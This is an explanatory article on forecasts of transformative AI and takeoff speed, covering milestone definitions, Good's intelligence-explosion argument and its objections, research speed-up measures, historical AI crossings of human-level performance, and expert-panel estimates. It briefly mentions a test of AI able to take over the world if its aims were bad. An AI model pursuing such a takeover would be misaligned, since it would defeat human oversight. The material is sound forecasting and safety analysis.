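# Short-horizon forecasts of transformative AI and how long AI stays near human level

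## The two questions and the argument that links them

Most forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) answer one of two questions. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone. A takeoff forecast estimates how long takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, will take. Human-level AI can do nearly all cognitive work about as well as skilled people, while superintelligence is vastly better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution, though forecasters apply several stricter or looser tests. Some forecasters now give substantial probability to transformative AI within one to five years, and many of them think the period near human level would be short.

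A forecaster's answer to one question does not determine the answer to the other. At the end of 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had a median of mid-2032 for AI that fully automates coding at a leading AI company. Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow within one year of that milestone and a 60% chance that it would follow within three, according to the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Lifland therefore considered automated coding fairly distant but thought superintelligence more likely than not to follow it quickly. Someone else could expect automated coding next year and decades of gradual improvement after it.

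Still, the two answers are related. AI that speeds up AI research brings the milestone nearer, and it keeps speeding up the remaining work afterwards. In 17% of all the AI Futures Model's simulation runs, the feedback from AI improving AI was at least as strong as in the group's earlier model, compared with 35% of the runs where superhuman coding arrived in 2027. Part of this link comes from the modellers' assumption that coding ability and research judgement improve together. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, is not sure the correlation is right, because if the milestone comes late, companies will by then own vast stocks of chips and takeoff could be extremely fast.

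### Choosing a milestone

Both questions need a defined starting point. The AI Futures Project has mostly stopped using the term AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost everything) and instead uses a sequence of narrower milestones. "Compute" in the table means computing power.

| Milestone | Test in plain words | Working definition in the AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|
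| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than give it up | With no human coders, the company goes as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. The AC may use 5% of its compute |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would prefer it, working alone, to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI | It chooses and interprets experiments as well as a staff made up entirely of copies of the company's top researcher, on 1% of the compute. It must also qualify as an AC |
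| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US |
| Superintelligence | Vastly better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task | In those same jobs, its lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional |

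The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a plain test for the AC. The test is based on what a company would give up, so an AI can pass it while still being worse than people at some kinds of programming.

The prediction "AGI by 2030" can mean very different things depending on how AGI is defined. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* arguing that existing AI already counts as AGI. On that reading the prediction has already come true. AI academics surveyed in 2023 gave much later dates, with a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task and 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain and probably reflects the wording of the questions more than anything about AI. In March 2025 the AI company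 Anthropic told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* explains that this meant AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, which is a much broader requirement than SAR.

Even the narrower terms change meaning. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) required a SAR to do the best human researcher's job 30 times faster and in 30 times as many copies. The later definition drops both multipliers, so SAR dates from April 2025 and November 2026 refer to different events.

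The choice of milestone matters most in the step from SAR to TED-AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect SAR in 2027 and put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, the blogger Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues against inferring the second claim from the first, because evidence that AI is automating AI research is not evidence that the resulting AI will be good at everything else.

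### Reading a probabilistic forecast

A careful forecaster gives a whole distribution, which shows for each year the probability that the milestone will have arrived by then. Ord works through Kokotajlo's distribution for TED-AI as it stood in early 2026. The most likely year was 2028, but the probability of arrival by then was only 27%. The median, the date by which arrival is as likely as not, was 2030. The middle 80% of the distribution ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

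The median is later than the most likely year because the distribution is lopsided: AI cannot arrive before today, but it could arrive very late. A newspaper that reported "Kokotajlo predicts 2028" would be naming a year by which Kokotajlo thought TED-AI would probably not exist. "Four years" is a better summary, but it leaves out a one-in-ten chance of arrival within a year and a one-in-ten chance of arrival more than 25 years away. Ord's median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. The two medians are not directly comparable because Ord used a different test, which was AI that could take over the world if its aims were bad and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress.

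This also affects how we should score forecasts. The early-2026 forecast gave a 73% chance that TED-AI would not arrive by the end of 2028. If it doesn't, that would count a little against Kokotajlo and in favour of people with later dates, but it would be far from a refutation.

Many forecasts are also conditional. Lifland and colleagues give their 2027 dates "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", whether by governments or companies. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to some milestone before 2028 on that condition. A reader who accepts this estimate but sees a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to push the milestone past that date should put the overall probability at 0.7 × 50%, or 35%. If the slowdown happens, missing the date doesn't count against the original forecast, because its condition wasn't met.

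Finally, a model's output can differ from what its builder believes. Lifland's parameters gave a median of late 2030 for automated coding, but Lifland moved this to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data.

### Good's argument and its modern form

The classic argument that AI would stay near human level only briefly comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind.

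Good's argument omits a step that later writers supplied, which is that the process repeats. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, describes successive generations, each creating a more intelligent one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, likewise notes that Good leaves implicit the repetition in which a first AI builds a second, which builds a third. But repetition alone does not produce an explosion, because each machine might be only slightly better than the last or take longer to build, so Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Good also starts with a machine already far more intelligent than humans, so the argument does not cover the period in which AI is merely as good as we are.

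The modern version starts lower, with AI that can do AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe the mechanism in two parts: AI enlarges the research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI, which enlarges the workforce again. Broken into premises, the argument runs:

1. AI will come to do AI research, or nearly all of it, as well as the people who do it now.
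2. A company can run this AI in very large numbers and at high speed on the chips it already has.
3. Such a workforce builds better AI sooner than people would, and better AI amounts to a still larger and more able workforce.
4. The gains from each round outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.
5. AI that becomes far better at AI research also becomes far better at other cognitive work.

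If all five hold, AI would not stay near human level for long. The fifth often goes unstated, but without it the argument leads only to a superb AI researcher, not to superintelligence.

To support the second premise, Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's current computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands. They assume that expert-level AI would need about as much computing power to run as today's systems do. For the third premise, they estimate that under full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

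One of the main objections, that some tasks are hard to automate, targets the first premise. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into engineers' tasks, such as coding an experiment and fixing its bugs, and scientists' tasks, such as forming hypotheses and deciding which experiments should get computing power. When the paper's expert workshop met in July 2025, AI helped most with engineering. If people still have to do the scientists' tasks, how fast they work will limit progress.

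One objection to the second and third premises is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and adding a million researchers adds no hardware. They may also duplicate one another's work. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calls the hardware constraint the best objection, but argues that thinking can replace computing power more readily in AI research than economists' estimates from other industries suggest. A related worry is that a large training run can take three months or more, and a cleverer researcher still has to wait for it. Ord proves that growth can approach infinity at a fixed date only if the time each cycle of the loop takes shrinks towards zero.

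Diminishing returns count against the fourth premise, because the same progress takes more and more work as researchers use up the easy ideas. Whether a growing AI workforce can overcome this depends on whether the returns to research effort (r) are above or below 1. Tadepalli disputes the fifth premise on behalf of people with long timelines, who hold that progress outside AI research depends on data that AI researchers cannot produce at their desks.

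None of these objections shows that takeoff must be slow, but an objector needs only one of them to be strong. The experts at the 2025 workshop who had strong views fell into two groups, one expecting rapid progress to very advanced AI and the other expecting slower progress and an early plateau. Toner and colleagues warn that new evidence may not settle the disagreement, because each group interprets it using its own assumptions about how AI research works.

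### Three measures of speed-up

Much of that evidence is given as a multiplier, such as AI making research "twice as fast" or staff "four times as productive". These multipliers can measure at least three different things.

Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they achieve with it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, illustrates a tenfold uplift by imagining each researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside. Having ten times as many staff would achieve much less than this, because people duplicate work and wait for one another. Faster software progress is the speed-up in finding better algorithms and training methods. Acceleration of overall progress is how many times faster AI's capabilities improve, from all causes, than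 at some earlier baseline rate.

In Ryan Greenblatt's worked example in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a labour uplift of 4 makes software progress only about 2.15 times as fast, because the researchers have no more chips for experiments than before. Overall progress is about 1.75 times as fast, because roughly a third of it comes from using more computing power in training, which faster researchers do not change. The same AI's speed-up therefore depends on whether it is measured in labour, software progress or overall progress. The exact figures depend on Greenblatt's guesses about how much labour and chips each contribute, but their order does not.

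Counts of output are an even less direct measure of research progress. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that this implies a labour uplift of about 2.8 if coding took up half of a researcher's time before AI, and less if the new code is padded or barely useful. Kwa also guesses that doubling software progress requires a labour uplift of about 3.5. Greenblatt uses the same formula but requires an uplift of 5.3, because Greenblatt's figure is for doubling overall progress.

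The distinction between labour uplift and overall progress matters a good deal for the forecasts from late 2026. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that AI is making overall progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. On Greenblatt's constants, that would take a labour uplift of about 3.7, which is much more than employees getting 70% more done.

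## How long AI stayed within the human range at single tasks

Good expected AI to leave human level behind quickly because it would design its own successors. Another argument for the same conclusion does not depend on AI designing its successors. On this view, the difference between the dullest person and the cleverest is so small on the scale of possible intelligence that AI improving at any steady pace would pass through the human range almost at once. This can be partly tested by looking at several single tasks in which AI has already gone from beginner to champion.

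### The narrow band

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made the argument in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). He draws intelligence as a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end and most of the space to the right of Einstein. People usually picture a shorter line that runs from the village idiot to Einstein. Those two have the same brain parts and perhaps some minor genetic differences, while the design of a chimpanzee's brain differs much more from both. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the same view in *Superintelligence* (2014), writing that a dumb person and a clever one "have nearly indistinguishable minds" (quoted on organism.earth).

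People usually infer that because an average person's brain is so similar to Einstein's, moving AI from one level to the other must take little work. In the Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), Scott Alexander describes how AI that reached mouse level in 2020 and chimpanzee level in 2030 might reach the average person's level on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's on 2 January. Almost no time would then separate AI useful enough to change the economy from AI capable enough to be dangerous. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* therefore treats the width of the human range as a safety question.

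Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, rejects this next step in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015). Grace imagines a yard full of rocket cars of the same design, some of which barely move because of a fault such as a broken fuel tank. Mending one might take an afternoon. Someone who has just built a first car from scratch and got it to two miles per hour is much further from matching the fast ones, because the broken rocket car already contains nearly all the design work. Less able people may likewise be faulty copies of a very good design. Harmful mutations arise in every generation, so people would differ in ability however hard it was to design a better mind. Grace's extreme example is a dead person, whose brain closely resembles a living one. AI passed a dead person's level of ability years ago without then quickly crossing the rest of the range.

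This reply shows that the inference from similar brains fails, but not that AI will cross the human range slowly. To estimate the speed, we need to look at how long AI has stayed within that range at single tasks.

### Six crossings

AI Impacts went through the record task by task, dating when AI reached roughly beginner level and when it matched strong or champion-level people.

| Task | Start | End | Years | Measure |
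|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957, beginner | 2006, above the best human rating | 49 | Elo ratings |
| Go | Before 1987, beginner | 2017, best in the world | More than 30 | Go ranks, then match results |
| English draughts | About 1956, beginner | 1994, close to the world's best player | About 38 | Games against people |
| StarCraft | 1998, beginner | 2018, strong professional | About 20 | Games against people |
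| Labelling photographs (ImageNet) | 2012, untrained person | 2015, trained person | 3 | Error rate with five guesses per image |
| Detecting diabetic eye disease | 1996, just below specialists | 2016, level with specialists | 20 | Share of diseased eyes caught and of healthy eyes cleared |

Chess has the clearest scale. On the Elo system, a lead of 400 points means that the stronger player should score about ten points for every one the weaker player scores. Beginners rate about 800. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a program at that level in 1957 and the program Rybka at 2902 in 2006, above the highest rating any person had reached by 2020. The starting figure comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source for it. The end date could instead be 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but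 winning one match doesn't prove that it was the stronger player overall.

The other games have rougher dates. Early Go programs did not play in human tournaments, so Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, uses informed guesses for the start of the period and dates its end to AlphaGo's defeat of the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. The draughts program Chinook became champion after six draws with Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew through illness. Because Chinook never beat Tinsley, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) calls it close to the best player. For StarCraft, a fast-moving war game, Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, ends the period at an AI's 5–0 win over a professional who ranked about 13th on that year's circuit. That win was in the sequel, StarCraft II, so the 20 years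 span two games.

AI appeared to cross the human range quickly on ImageNet, an image-labelling test. Five people who were tested had a median error rate of 19%, and a neural network beat that in 2012 with 15.3%. By 2015 another network had reached 4.5%, slightly better than the 5.1% of a person who had studied the categories, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). People found the test hard partly because they had to know the names of dog breeds. Karlsson, in *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition*, describes a later test that allowed several labels per picture. On objects, the median person scored 99% and the best model 95%, so AI may not have finished crossing the human range in 2015.

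Most of these crossings took decades, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI would cross the human range in a day. But they start with beginners, whereas a takeoff starts at the level of skilled people. Professional chess starts at a rating of about 2200. If programs had gained points at a constant rate from 1957 to 2006, they would have taken about 16 of those 49 years to get from that rating to Rybka's. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* notes that on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, AI took only two or three years to get from the lower end of champions' play to beating the best.

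Even the top part of the human range can take AI a long time to cross. In 1996 a program caught 88.4% of cases of diabetic eye disease and correctly cleared 83.5% of healthy eyes, while specialists averaged 82% and 95%. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, Johnson found no system that beat the specialists on both measures before Google's matched them in late 2016. Johnson gives the gap as about ten years, but the dates are twenty years apart. For most of that time, researchers lacked a method that worked well enough. The time AI takes to cross the human range therefore depends on how long researchers go without such a method, as well as on how wide the range is.

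The sample may also include too many slow cases. Most of AI Impacts' examples are board games, and the group had not properly examined tasks such as arithmetic. One of Alexander's readers pointed out that we only hold contests between people and computers when both have a chance of winning. Nobody holds one for compiling spreadsheets, for example. Tasks where computers crossed the human range in one jump would therefore rarely appear on such a list.

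### People and chess programs together

According to Slate Star Codex, people were still better than programs at some parts of chess long after Deep Blue's win, and a person working with a program could beat either one alone. Programs calculated much further ahead than people but misjudged some positions, especially when a plan took many moves to work. A person could catch some of those errors, or choose a move when two programs recommended different ones. In 2005, two amateurs running three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mixture of people and machines.

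The advantage faded as programs improved and a person who overruled one was increasingly likely to be wrong. Nobody recorded a clear end date. If the advantage ended in the mid-2010s, as commentators often suggest, people still added something for 15 to 20 years after the world champion lost.

This suggests that people could keep contributing to AI research for a while after AI becomes better at it than the best researcher, as long as they are sometimes right where the AI is wrong. The number of years doesn't carry over from chess, because it depends on how fast the machine improves and how much work is lost while it waits for the person. A chess player who takes a minute to check a move uses up a minute in which the program could have searched deeper. If an AI could do a week's research overnight, much more work would be lost during the wait.

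People can also learn from chess programs. Bilalic and Vaci (2024), in *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, analyse 2.8 million decisions by elite players and say AI has arguably improved human play. The top of the human range is therefore not quite fixed, although programs have improved much more than players have.

### Much faster crossings in 2026

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small puzzle games played on a grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions and have to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. To score a model on a level, the foundation divides the number of moves taken by a typical person who completed the level by the number the model took, then squares the result. A model that takes ten times as many moves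 as the person therefore gets 1%.

In March 2026 the best frontier model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. In August the news site The Decoder reported a score of 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at the start of September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% in November.

Those scores are from the standard setup, where a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. An adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. On this setup, GPT-6 Astra had already scored 99.9% in September, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 100%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as many did at the time, because the two models took the test under different conditions.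 The fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a rise of about 55 percentage points.

The scoring probably makes the change in ability look more sudden than it was. A model that solved every level in five times the usual number of moves would score only 4%. On a version of one game, Opus 4.6 scored zero by itself and 97.1% with a hand-built set of aids, though the same aids left it at zero on another game. Some of the ability evidently existed in March, but the standard setup didn't bring it out. The human standard is also lower than in chess. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels, but those players were members of the public, not champions.

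AI progressed nearly as fast in mathematics, and at a much higher level. When the research group Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems by professional mathematicians, in November 2024, the best models solved under 2% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on Tier 4, a harder tier that Epoch had added later. FrontierMath has no scale of human skill from beginner to champion, so it is better for showing that AI has passed a certain point than for measuring how long AI took to cross the human range. Contests and research provide a rough scale. AI systems first reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, in July 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI reports, Astra had helped to solve long-standing open problems. AI therefore took 14 months or less to go from the level of the best teenagers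 to helping to solve problems that professionals had been unable to solve.

### Why single tasks are an imperfect guide

A model can be far above people at one task and below them at another, so the eight months of ARC-AGI-3 should not simply replace the 49 years of chess as the crossing time. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in the tables where Astra got a nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, it came last on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Its score on a hacking benchmark fell from 100% to 39% on a rebuilt version without historical vulnerabilities. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies' claims, called the ARC result impressive but expected plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks. ARC Prize also declines to call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world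 often lacks.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* questions whether AI can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. The usual view ranks a narrow system below humans even when it beats them at its one task, because it can do little else. If there is no single scale, there is no single date on which AI reaches human level, and AI may take a long time to cross the human range in a whole job even if it crosses quickly in each skill. Suppose a job needs ten skills, and AI starts on a new one each year and takes a year to cross the human range in it. AI would then take ten years to cross the range in all ten skills.

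Something similar seems to have happened with language models, which passed people at some kinds of work while still failing at others that people find easy. Yudkowsky conceded in 2025 that the distance from village idiot to Einstein had been greater than expected, but added that it was less than 7% of AI's 75-year journey. That is about five years, much longer than Alexander's two days in January.

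The games also lacked self-improvement, the mechanism that matters most to people who expect a fast takeoff. A program that plays better chess is no better at writing chess programs, so there was no reason to expect a dramatic change when programs overtook the champion, and none occurred. By AI Impacts' figures, the best chess programs gained about 43 Elo points a year on their way to passing people and about 47 a year from 2006 to 2020, though Elo is an imperfect measure. AI Impacts accepts that its crossing times are a weaker guide to a future in which AI improves itself. The crossings of 2026 may already reflect a little of that effect, since AI was probably speeding up research at companies such as Anthropic by then.

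## Estimates from base rates, multiplied steps and expert panels

The time AI took to master chess or Go is a poor guide to when it will be able to do nearly everything. Several forecasters have estimated the chance of this happening by a given date, using methods that don't model AI progress. Some base their estimates on how many years of attempts have failed, some multiply the probabilities of the steps required, and some ask a panel of experts.

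### Counting the years of failure

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, written in 2021 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson tried to estimate what probability someone with very limited information should give to AGI by 2036. This imagined person went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that founded AI as a field, and learns each year only how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has yet built AGI. Davidson defines AGI as a program, or a set of programs, that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost.

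The simplest method is Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. After n failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 2). By 2020 researchers had failed to build AGI for 64 years, so the rule gave a 1/66 chance of success in the following year and about a 20% chance by 2036. But the rule would also have given the Dartmouth researchers a 50% chance of AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years, which is far too high for such an ambitious project.

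Davidson therefore adds a starting estimate of how hard the project is. If the chance of success in the first year is 1/N, then after n failed years the chance for the next year is

1 / (N + n/v)

where v, the number of "virtual successes", sets how firmly the forecaster holds the starting estimate. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives a small example. Start with a chance of 1/100 and set v to 1. A hundred failed years then halve the chance to 1/200. If v is 10, the same hundred failures lower it only to 1/110.

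Davidson mostly sets v to 1. To choose N, Davidson looked at how often people had succeeded at comparable things, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to build, and settled on a first-year chance of about 1/300. The 64 failures since then have hardly changed this, lowering the chance to 1/364 a year, which gives about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. To get a much lower figure, someone would have to have believed in 1956 that AGI would probably take many hundreds or thousands of years.

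Years are a crude measure of effort, though. Davidson also tried counting trials by either each 1% increase in total researcher-years or each 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system. Both quantities were growing fast, so the years up to 2036 would add many trials relative to the number so far. The central estimate rose to 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computing power. Davidson gave each of the three measures a weight of 30%, put the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible, and arrived at an overall estimate of 8%. Other inputs that Davidson found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

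In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, used this result to decide how sceptical to be before looking at the details of AI. He concluded that a few decades of failure are weak evidence against success in the next few. Karnofsky's estimate for transformative AI was about 50% by 2060, while Davidson's method gives 13% for AGI by then. Most of Karnofsky's probability therefore came from evidence that the method leaves out.

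That omission matters more now than it did in 2021. Davidson warned then that the near-term figures were probably too high, because AI was nowhere near AGI. By the end of 2026, the person in isolation would have counted six more failed years and lowered the yearly chance from 1/364 to 1/370, without knowing that AI had meanwhile begun solving open problems in mathematics. The 8% is a reasonable starting point, but someone who has followed AI since 2021 has little reason to keep that estimate.

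### Multiplying the steps

Davidson's method does not require a view about what is still missing. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, instead list everything they think has to happen. They wrote for an Open Philanthropy essay contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at roughly 10% to 45%. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI with a background in semiconductor physics.

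Their test is very demanding. AI must be able to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at or below human cost, which they set at $25 an hour. That has to cover training and any robot body, and the AI must be widely used by 2043. An AI that advised governments and wrote well-cited scientific papers would fail if it cost too much to run, and a company could have a Superhuman AI Researcher for years without meeting the test.

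| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
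| AI itself does not cause a delay, for example by advising one | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The five technical steps multiply to 1.1%. The other five leave a 38% chance of avoiding every derailment, and 38% of 1.1% is 0.4%.

The lowest figure, 16%, rests on a comparison with the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that a human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least 10,000 times more than some earlier estimates. They reason that a real neuron is far more complex than an artificial one and computes even when it isn't firing. At 2023 prices, that much computation would cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour. They expected hardware to eventually become at most about a hundred times cheaper, so AI would also have to use far less computation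 than a brain.

The 40% estimate for faster learning is based on how people acquire skills. An AI chef that has to bake a hundred soufflés one after another, learning from each, would be no faster than a human chef. If AI needed the 20 to 30 years of experience that a skilled professional needs, it would miss 2043 even if someone invented the right algorithm tomorrow.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. A forecaster can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages and overlooking other ways it may happen. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that their steps are generic and don't assume any particular kind of algorithm, and that each probability already assumes success in the earlier steps. Without that assumption, their figure for chips and power would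 have been much lower than 46%.

This second reply matters because correlation between steps can make them much more likely to all succeed than if they were independent. Five independent steps that each have a 50% chance all succeed about 3% of the time. Suppose instead that AGI is equally likely to be easy, so that each step has a 90% chance, or hard, so that each has a 10% chance. Each step on its own still has a 50% chance, but all five now succeed about 30% of the time, because one success is a sign that AGI is easy. Multiplication still gives the right answer if the forecaster updates each probability on the earlier successes, which here means multiplying 50%, 82%, 89%, 90% and 90% rather than 50% five times.

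The dispute is about whether Allyn-Feuer and Sanders updated enough, and on some steps they probably didn't. Much of their worry about war concerns a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where nearly all advanced AI chips were made in 2023. But if chip production has already grown massively, as the fifth step requires, Taiwan should matter less. Sanders accepted that their estimate might be too pessimistic for this reason. Similarly, strict regulation would slow algorithms and hardware too, so if both have already succeeded, such regulation is probably not in place.

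Critics also noticed that the list includes events that would slow AI down but none that would speed it up, such as a government crash programme in wartime. Sanders agreed that including these would give much higher numbers. The critics thought the most important omission was AI that speeds up its own development. Sanders doubted that this would change much by 2043, arguing that if AI did half the work of OpenAI's roughly 400 employees, the company would have the output of about 800 but would still be waiting for chips to run its experiments. This argument is an early version of the hardware objection to a fast takeoff, and the 0.4% estimate depends heavily on it.

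Events since 2023 have mainly tested the first three steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought the algorithms lacked something fundamental, and pointed to the unreliability of chatbots. In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark collects evidence of how much has changed, including METR's estimates of the longest tasks AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. These estimates rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in 2026. AI has also learned programming and mathematics in far less than 20 years, because developers can run huge numbers of attempts in parallel and check the answers automatically. The 40% estimate for fast learning now looks much too low for such work, but it may still be about right for jobs such as managing people, where feedback is slow and hard to simulate.

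The cost estimate also now looks too high, at least for desk work. Using the lower figure for the brain's computation, running one human equivalent would take about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, say that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. Nobody could serve that many people if each conversation needed anything like 100,000 chips. AI that could do every job might need much more computation than today's systems, but today's systems already do hours of skilled work with very little. Sanders said that lowering the brain estimate by a factor of 10 to 100 would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16%.

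The remaining steps are harder to score. Companies have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, which makes the fifth step more likely, but nobody yet sells cheap robots that can do most physical jobs. War, pandemics and depressions haven't stopped AI development so far, but most of the 20 years are still to come.

If a critic raised the five technical steps to 90%, 80%, 50%, 85% and 80%, their product would rise from 1.1% to 24%, and the unchanged risk of derailment would bring the total to 9%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said that readers would find it difficult to get above 10%, and within their framework that is roughly right. But the total is low largely because the estimate requires robots and mass deployment and includes the risk of derailment. It is therefore weak evidence against AI that outperforms researchers by 2028, and they thought AGI that fell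 short of their test was much more likely by 2043.

### Asking forecasters and researchers

A panel can weigh evidence that is hard to put into a formula, though it may be difficult to tell how the members weighed it. In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked two small groups a question about faster AI progress. One group had eight people with experience forecasting AI, and the other had ten "superforecasters", who have excellent records on general questions about world events. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* gives the results.

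The question was whether effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Effective compute is the computation used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. This is a high bar because the growth compounds. If effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year to qualify.

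The median AI expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. The organisers then asked both groups to suppose that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5%. The groups therefore disagreed about acceleration mostly because they disagreed about whether AI would become that good at research. Neither group thought such an AI would make a threefold acceleration likely, but the experts thought it more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers. They may have seen month-long projects as only part of a researcher's job.

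The groups disagreed much more about social consequences. They estimated the chances of extreme events, such as the world's energy consumption halving or doubling in a single year. The median expert gave each event more than an 18% chance, and the median superforecaster gave each less than 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration did not close this gap. With only 18 participants, the exact medians deserve little weight, and METR warns that some of them are fragile.

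Larger surveys have the opposite problem. They reach many people but can't explore what each one means. The 2023 survey of AI researchers went to people who had published at leading conferences, and 2,778 replied. Their median forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who work on the gravest risks to humanity, surveyed attendees. The 59 who agreed to share their answers had a median forecast of 2033 for AGI, and 73% of them gave it at least a 50% chance by 2035.

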